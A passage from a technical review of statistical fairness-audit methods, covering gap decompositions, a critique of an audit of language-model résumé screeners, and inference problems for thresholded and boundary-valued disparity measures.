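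The gap itself is probably large, though. At γ = 1.11, the bounds can separate only if white patients are treated at a rate at least about 23% higher than comparable Black patients, since 1.11² is 1.23. On synthetic data with a known γ of 1.5, the corrected bounds contained the true rates far more often than plug-in bounds did.

### Splitting a disparity into parts

An institution that finds a gap usually wants to know what produces it. Yu and Elwert split a raw gap according to the role of one intervening variable, such as a college degree. They ask about interventions on the degree, so group membership can remain purely descriptive. Let T be 1 for graduates, Y⁰ a person's income without a degree, τ the effect of a degree on that person's income, and E_g and Cov_g the average and covariance within group g. Income is Y⁰ + Tτ, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus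 a covariance. The raw gap is therefore the sum of four parts:

| Part | Formula | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | E_1[Y⁰] − E_0[Y⁰] | Differences that would exist if nobody had a degree |
| Prevalence | E_0[τ](E_1[T] − E_0[T]) | Group 1 graduates more often |
| Effect | E_1[T](E_1[τ] − E_0[τ]) | A degree pays more in group 1 |
| Selection | Cov_1(T, τ) − Cov_0(T, τ) | Graduation goes more to those who gain most in group 1 |

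Each part has its own efficient influence function. The average of Y⁰ in group g has influence function 1(G=g)(Ỹ − E_g[Y⁰])/p_g, where Ỹ is the pseudo-outcome. The influence function of the average income with a degree has the same form, and the product rule gives the rest. The four influence functions add up to that of the raw gap, and an auditor can compute a confidence interval for each part from one set of fitted models. The split depends on a convention, since the prevalence part could use group 1's average effect instead of group 0's.

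Yu and Elwert applied the method to 2,008 Americans aged 14 to 17 in 1979, comparing children from the top and bottom 40% of parental income. By ages 35 to 44, the children from poorer families ranked 21 percentiles lower in income on average. The college graduation rate was 34% in the richer group and 9% in the poorer group, and a degree raised income by 11 to 15 percentiles. The prevalence part is therefore about 0.25 × 13 = 3 percentiles, or 15% of the gap.

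The baseline part made up nearly 90% of the gap, so most of the gap was unrelated to college. Selection reduced the gap by about 7%, because poorer students who graduated tended to be those who gained most, while the opposite was true of richer students. This reduction was statistically significant with three machine learning methods but not with parametric models. Yu and Elwert estimate that an unrecorded factor would have to be about three times as strong as educational expectations to remove the prevalence part.

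A second version compares only students with the same score on an achievement test. The prevalence part then falls to 3–6% of the gap. This version requires estimating five nuisance functions, and Yu and Elwert warn that machine learning methods usually don't converge fast enough to guarantee valid intervals for three of its five parts.

### An audit of language-model résumé screeners

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) audits language models that score job applicants. It decomposes the effect of sex or race on a score into a part that passes through education and experience, a part that passes through name and address, and a direct part. It separates these parts because US law lets an employer defend a disparity that comes from job-related qualifications, but not one that comes from names or addresses used as proxies for race or sex.

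The audit needed résumés with realistic links between these variables. Yu, Park and Moon sampled sex, race, age, state and education from a 2023 US census survey, predicted years of experience using a long-running household survey, and drew names from official records. They used fixed rules to turn the profiles into 60,884 résumés across five occupations, including nurses and construction labourers. Four language models scored the text from 0 to 100, and four models that read images scored pictures of the résumés with and without a synthetic photo. These 12 combinations of model and résumé format, across five occupations and two protected attributes, make 120 cases. The estimator combines cross-fitted regressions with weighted residual corrections.

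The total effect of sex is a gap adjusted for the covariates age and race. The table gives results for accountants' text résumés, in points, with positive numbers favouring men.

| Model | Total | Direct | Names and addresses | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 2.2 | −2.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |

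In 49 of the 80 cases without photos, the direct effect was significantly different from zero. Yu, Park and Moon conclude that the models infer sex or race from the rest of the résumé and use it, so deleting explicit demographic details doesn't prevent discrimination. In 6 of the 120 cases, direct and indirect effects cancelled, so an audit of the total effect alone would miss them. In 53 cases, both qualifications and proxies had significant effects. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases.

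The estimated direct effects without photos are hard to believe. A model can learn the applicant's sex only from the résumé, which was generated using only name, state, education, experience and age. Among résumés that match on all of these, the score can't depend on sex, so the true direct effect is zero. If the model infers sex from the name, any resulting effect counts as part of the effect through the name.

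The likely cause is a combination of coarse categories and poor overlap. To stabilise the estimates, the analysis grouped first names as typically male, typically female or neutral, states into four regions and education into three levels. Differences within these categories then look like direct effects. Estimating the direct effect also requires the scores of men with typically female names, and there are very few such men. Consistent with this explanation, the interval for Mistral's direct effect (−1.1 to 3.0) is much wider than the one for its total effect (2.1 to 2.7).

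Gemini's direct effect of 5.3 and name effect of −6.2 are therefore probably parts of a single effect that was poorly divided. Adding the two columns gives a more credible estimate of the effect of names and addresses, which is between −1.0 and 0.3 points for three of the models and 2.5 points for Mistral. The total effects are more trustworthy, since men and women of the same age and race are both common among accountants.

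Yu, Park and Moon say they can't check their estimates against a known truth, and suggest building models with deliberately injected bias to make this possible. The résumés without photos already provide part of such a test, because an accurate method should find direct effects near zero in all 80 cases.

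## Thresholded gaps and other cases where the method breaks down

Many institutions turn a probability into a decision with a cutoff. A lender might approve applicants whose chance of repayment is at least 70%. An auditor may want to know what gap in decisions would result if the lender applied the cutoff to the true outcome probability. Let D_c(x) be 1 if D(x) is at least c, and 0 otherwise. The thresholded gap is

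E[D_c(X) | G=1] − E[D_c(X) | G=0].

If the cutoff is part of a model the lender already uses, the gap is a fixed-rule gap and the earlier formulas apply. Problems arise when the cutoff applies to D itself, which the auditor has to learn.

### What happens at the cutoff

Suppose a single feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with D(x) = x and π(x) = x, and that G and Y are independent given X. Each group is then half the population. A cutoff of 0.7 selects 51% of group 1 and 9% of group 0, so the thresholded gap is 0.42.

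If a fitted model is 0.01 too high everywhere, it selects everyone with X above 0.69, and the gap becomes 0.428. The same error would leave the outcome-probability gap unchanged. It changes the thresholded gap because it flips decisions for people near the cutoff, where D(X) has density 1.4 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0. The gap therefore moves by about 0.8 times the error.

The thresholded gap therefore depends on D at a single point, which rules out an influence function. Consider a path that changes outcomes only for people whose X lies in a band of width w around 0.7. Its score is Y − D(X) inside the band and zero outside. Along this path D(0.7) has slope 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the gap has slope 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.168, however narrow the band is. The variance of the score is about 0.21w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an influence function φ would need

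Var(φ) ≥ 0.168²/(0.21w) = 0.134/w.

This is about 13 for a band of width 0.01 and 1,340 for a band of width 0.0001. No function with finite variance satisfies the inequality for every band, so there is no influence function and no efficiency bound.

The same thing happens with several continuous features. *Thin Sets Are Not Equally Thin* (Chen and Gao, 2025) derives the slope of such quantities as an integral over the surface where the unknown function equals the cutoff. For the gap, the integrand is proportional to the change in D times f_1(x) − f_0(x), divided by the steepness of D. An influence function would have to be infinite on this surface, which contains a vanishing share of the population. The problem disappears only in special cases, such as a cutoff of 0.5 in the example, where the two groups are equally common.

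Chen and Gao also prove that if D has smoothness s, any estimator's error is at least of order n^(−s/(2s+1)), regardless of the number of features. With s = 2 and 10,000 records, this is 0.025, up to a constant, compared with 0.01 for the usual 1/√n. Their confidence intervals allow for this slower rate. To construct them, they fit the unknown function by regression on a limited set of basis functions. Among combinations of these functions, the slope does have a Riesz representer. The representer's size determines the standard error and grows as the analyst adds functions. In their simulations, coverage was close to 95%.

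### The 2025 formula and the 2026 condition

The 2025 version of Asemota and Hooker's paper gave the fixed-rule formula, with D_c in place of h, as the efficient influence function for the thresholded gap. The point-mass method produces this formula when the features are discrete and D(x) never equals c, because a tiny share of extra records can't push any value of D across the cutoff. This result doesn't carry over to continuous features, where some people are always close enough to the cutoff to cross it.

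The October 2026 revision no longer claims an efficient influence function for this gap. It proves that the estimator is asymptotically normal, with the same formula for its variance, if few people are near the cutoff and the fitted model is accurate enough. The condition on people near the cutoff is called a margin condition, and Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker adapt it from work by Audibert and Tsybakov on classification. For small ε and both groups, it requires

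P(|D(X) − c| ≤ ε | G=g) ≤ C·ε^η

for some constant C. The exponent η describes how quickly people thin out close to the cutoff.

To prove this, let Δ be the largest error of D̂ at any feature value. The fitted and true decisions can differ only for people whose D(X) is within Δ of the cutoff, and the condition limits their share of each group to C·Δ^η. If this share shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of evaluation records, the wrong decisions have a negligible effect on the estimate.

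| People near the cutoff | Exponent η | How fast the largest error in D̂ must shrink |
|---|---|---|
| D(X) has a bounded density there | 1 | faster than n^(−1/2) |
| The density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the cutoff | 2 | faster than n^(−1/4) |
| Nobody within a fixed distance of the cutoff | any | any rate |

The top row is the ordinary case, and its requirement is very demanding. Even a correctly specified logistic regression has errors of order 1/√m with m training records, so the training set would have to be much larger than the evaluation set. Cross-fitting can't meet the requirement, because it trains and evaluates on the same number of records. With η = 2 the required rate is the usual n^(−1/4), but it applies to the largest error, whereas the outcome-probability gap needs only a small average error. An auditor would also need a reason to believe that people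 are scarce at the institution's cutoff, which is usually not the case when D is smooth and the features are continuously distributed.

The last row applies to the small population from the first section when the cutoff is 0.5, since D is 0.7 or 0.3 for everyone. If the cutoff is 0.7 instead, D equals the cutoff for everyone with X = 1. The true rule selects all of these people, which gives a gap of 0.60. But the estimate of D(1) falls below 0.7 in about half of all samples, however large the samples are, and the estimated gap is then zero.

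When the conditions hold, the auditor proceeds as in a fixed-model audit, estimating the gap as the difference between the two groups' selection rates under the fitted rule and computing the interval as if that rule were fixed. This calculation includes no residual correction or allowance for training error, so its validity depends on the condition that makes this error negligible.

In the example with D(x) = x, the fixed-rule standard error with 2,000 evaluation records is 0.018. Suppose the model's prediction at the cutoff has a standard deviation of 0.02, about the same as an average of 500 people's outcomes. This adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the estimated gap, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true gap about 86% of the time. With 20,000 evaluation records and the same training set, coverage falls to 49%.

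The thresholded version of equal opportunity requires a positive outcome as well as membership in group g, in both the formula and the margin condition. Its sensitivity to errors can be quite different from that of parity. In the example, the thresholded equal-opportunity gap is 0.44, close to the parity gap, but a model that is 0.01 too high everywhere moves it by only 0.002, compared with 0.008 for parity. The change is small because, among people with positive outcomes, the densities of D(X) at the cutoff are similar in the two groups (1.47 in group 1 and 1.26 in group 0).

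### Replacing the cutoff with a ramp

One remedy is to change the estimand slightly so that it has an influence function. Replace the jump at c with a ramp S(u) that rises in a straight line from 0 at c − w/2 to 1 at c + w/2. The smoothed gap is

E[S(D(X)) | G=1] − E[S(D(X)) | G=0].

It equals the average of the thresholded gaps over all cutoffs between c − w/2 and c + w/2, which makes it easy to explain in an audit report.

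The derivation for the outcome-probability gap needs only one change. When D changes at some feature value, S(D) changes by the slope S′(D) times as much, so the outcome term gains this factor:

φ_w = α(x)·S′(D(x))·(y − D(x)) + g(S(D(x)) − Ψ_1)/p_1 − (1 − g)(S(D(x)) − Ψ_0)/p_0.

Here Ψ_g is the average of S(D(X)) in group g. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (Zhang, 2025) proves the corresponding formula for a population average of any continuously differentiable function of an outcome probability. The ramp is not differentiable at its two corners, but the formula still holds if nobody's D(X) lies exactly on a corner. Setting S(u) = u recovers the influence function of the outcome-probability gap.

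For the ramp, S′ is 1/w inside the band and zero outside. The one-step estimator adds the full-sample average of a term that equals α̂(X)(Y − D̂(X))/w for people whose fitted probability is in the band and zero for everyone else. With w = 0.1, the factor 1/w multiplies each residual in the band by ten. In the example, the variance of the outcome term is about 0.134/w, the same expression used to show that the unsmoothed gap has no influence function.

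The table gives the bias and standard error in the example, assuming accurate nuisance functions. The true thresholded gap is 0.42, and the smoothed gap is 0.42 − w²/6.

| Width w | Smoothing bias | Standard error, n = 2,000 | Standard error, n = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.0267 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 0.2 | −0.0067 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | −0.0017 | 0.031 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | −0.0004 | 0.041 | 0.0041 |

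A smoothing width of 0.2 is fine for 2,000 records, where the bias is about a quarter of the standard error. With 200,000 records, the same width gives a confidence interval that contains the true thresholded gap only 23% of the time. The width therefore has to shrink as the sample grows, as *Data-adaptive smoothing for optimal-rate estimation of possibly non-regular parameters* (2017) explains for smoothed estimands in general. Shrinking it raises the variance, so the standard error falls more slowly than 1/√n.

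*Kernel Smoothing of the Treatment Effect CDF* (Levy and van der Laan, 2018) derives the same trade-off for the share of people whose expected benefit from a treatment is at or below some level. The variance is also of order 1/w, and smoothing removes the estimator's double robustness. One part of the remainder is the usual product of two nuisance errors, divided by w. Another part is of order Δ²/w, where Δ is the largest error in the estimated treatment effect, and it remains even when the analyst knows everyone's probability of treatment exactly, as in a randomised trial. For the smoothed gap, the corresponding part depends on the largest error in D̂, so an accurate π̂ can't make up for a poor outcome model.

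The correction still helps. If D̂ is 0.02 too high everywhere in the example and π̂ is correct, the uncorrected thresholded gap is too large by 0.015, while the smoothed one-step estimate with w = 0.1 differs from the true smoothed gap by 0.0008.

Some analysts keep the smoothing fixed and widen the interval by the largest bias it could cause. Zhang does this when smoothing the minimum of two probabilities, where the bias can't exceed log(2)/t for a smoothing parameter t, or 0.014 at the value of 50 used in the simulations. Smoothing a cutoff has no such general limit, because the smoothed value for a person just beside the cutoff can be off by as much as a half. In the example with w = 0.1, smoothing errors for people in the band could shift the gap by about 0.05 in either direction, which is 30 times the actual bias. The simplest solution is to report the smoothed gap as the estimand, with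 the smoothing width fixed in advance.

### Why smoothing works better for a maximum

Smoothing is more successful for estimands that contain a maximum or a minimum, such as the bounds for audits in which group membership is not recorded. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, study the average outcome when everyone receives the treatment that is best for people with their features. This is the average of a maximum over treatments, which has a kink wherever two treatments are equally good. They replace the maximum with the softmax, a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the larger values:

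(u_1·e^(βu_1) + u_2·e^(βu_2)) / (e^(βu_1) + e^(βu_2)).

A larger β brings the softmax closer to the maximum. When the two values are equal, the softmax is exact, whereas the softplus, a common alternative, is too high by log(2)/β. This difference matters if many people respond equally to both treatments. The softmax has a small bias near a tie, so its overall bias depends on how many people are nearly tied. If the difference between the two values, excluding exact ties, has a bounded density near zero, the bias is of order 1/β².

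The bias is then negligible if β grows faster than n^(1/4). But a larger β also makes the function more sharply curved, which magnifies the effect of squared errors in the outcome model. With β just above n^(1/4), the errors themselves must shrink slightly faster than n^(−3/8), instead of the usual n^(−1/4). At 10,000 records that is roughly 0.03 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. If the estimates of the other nuisance functions also converge fast enough, the interval is valid for the unsmoothed quantity, and its width shrinks like 1/√n. Whitehouse and colleagues also apply the method to calibration error, the average distance between a model's scores and the outcome rates at those scores.

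A maximum has only a kink, so the slope and influence function of its smoothed version stay bounded as β grows. The thresholded gap doesn't get this benefit because a cutoff is a jump, and the slope of a smoothed jump grows without limit.

An auditor can sometimes choose an estimand with a kink instead. For example, the gap between groups in the average of max(D(X) − c, 0) measures how far people exceed the cutoff, counting those below it as zero. In the example it is 0.081 − 0.009 = 0.072. This estimand has a bounded influence function, in which only people above the cutoff contribute an outcome term:

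α(x)·D_c(x)·(y − D(x)) + the usual membership terms.

It doesn't give the difference in approval rates, however, and a regulator who wants that figure will still need the thresholded gap.

### Influence functions that are zero for everyone

Other estimands have an influence function that vanishes exactly where an auditor most wants to use it. An example is the conditional mutual information between group and outcome given the features, which Asemota and Hooker use to detect unequal treatment of people with identical files. It is the average of the log ratio

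log[ P(G, Y | X) / (P(G | X)·P(Y | X)) ].

The average log ratio is zero if group and outcome are independent given the features, and positive otherwise. Its efficient influence function is the log ratio minus this average. Under independence the ratio is 1 for everyone, so the log ratio and the influence function are both zero.

Any smooth measure that is zero at parity and positive elsewhere has an influence function of zero at parity, because a smooth function is flat at its minimum. For the squared gap, the influence function is 2 × gap × φ, where φ is the influence function of the gap. In the audit of 1,000 people, the gap of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.039, and its 95% interval excludes zero. The interval for the squared gap runs from −0.005 to 0.025 and includes zero. It excludes zero only when the estimated gap is at least 3.92 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is zero,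 this interval covers it 99.99% of the time instead of 95%, so it misses many disparities that the interval for the gap would detect.

The one-step correction also fails when the true value of the disparity measure is at its minimum. Suppose the true gap is zero and the fitted gap is e. The plug-in estimate of the squared gap is e², and the slope there is 2e. Following that slope back to a gap of zero gives e² − 2e² = −e², which is as far below the true value as the plug-in estimate was above it. For conditional mutual information, both errors have a size of about half the average squared correlation between group and outcome given the features, under the fitted model.

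Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker tested a one-step and a targeted estimator on data where independence held, using boosted trees to fit the joint probabilities of group and outcome. In the coupling experiment, they set the weight of a random component that group and outcome could share to zero, and used half the records for training. In the conditioning experiment, five of 30 features influenced both group and outcome, and the model included all five. The last column shows the share of one-sided tests that wrongly rejected independence.

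| Experiment | Records | Estimator | Bias | Coverage | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, 100 repetitions | 10,000 | One-step | −0.0097 | 0% | 0% |
| Coupling, 100 repetitions | 10,000 | Targeted | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% |
| Conditioning, 200 repetitions | 5,000 | One-step | −0.0186 | 3% | 0% |
| Conditioning, 200 repetitions | 5,000 | Targeted | 0.0006 | 97% | 9% |

The one-step estimates are negative on average, although the true quantity cannot be negative. We would expect a bias of −0.0097 if the model's estimates included spurious correlations of about 0.14 between group and outcome.

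Targeting removes almost all of the bias, partly because the targeted estimate can't be negative. But 100% coverage doesn't validate the interval, since a valid 95% interval would miss the truth about 5% of the time. The interval relies on the estimate divided by its standard error being approximately normal, which follows from an average of influence values with positive variance. At independence that variance is zero, so the theory doesn't establish how the ratio behaves. The interval for the squared gap also has nearly perfect coverage, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the coupling experiment, the estimates had a mean of 0.00013 and a standard deviation of about 0.00015. Since they can't be negative, they pile up near zero instead of forming a bell curve around it.

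The conditioning experiment confirms that the rule isn't calibrated. The same estimator wrongly rejected independence in 9% of the conditioning repetitions and in none of the coupling repetitions. An auditor can't tell in advance which error rate to expect. This weakens the finding for Adult-Income, where the interval of 0.0003 to 0.0014 excludes zero.

The 2025 version used the same data but concluded that income and sex were conditionally independent. Its estimate of the conditional mutual information rounded to zero, and both ends of the interval were slightly negative. It also gave the true value in its simulated independence case as 0.0598, which the revision corrects to exactly zero. Asemota and Hooker already judged the estimator unsuitable for inference in 2025 and suggested that a hypothesis test might work better.

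*Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures at the boundary* (2023) develops estimators for measures of this kind, including measures of dependence. When the true value is zero, the estimators converge at the 1/√n rate and have a distribution manageable enough for an analyst to calibrate a test.

An auditor can also test a signed measure, such as the average conditional covariance E[κ(X)]. Its influence function, (G − π(X))(Y − D(X)) − E[κ(X)], doesn't vanish at independence, so the ordinary interval works under the same conditions as for the outcome-probability gap. But favouritism towards group 1 at some feature values can cancel favouritism towards group 0 at others.

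Splitting people by features into a few categories chosen in advance reduces this risk. The auditor averages (G − π̂(X))(Y − D̂(X)) within each category, divides each average by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. With five categories, the sum exceeds 11.07 in 5% of large samples if group and outcome are independent given the features. The test can still miss favouritism that cancels within a category.

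The outcome-probability gap has the same weakness when the features predict neither group nor outcome. π(x) and D(x) are then constant, and every influence value is zero. The gap is truly zero, but the usual interval has no theoretical justification. An auditor whose models predict group and outcome no better than the overall rates should report that the features are uninformative, and not present a very narrow interval around zero as precise evidence of parity.
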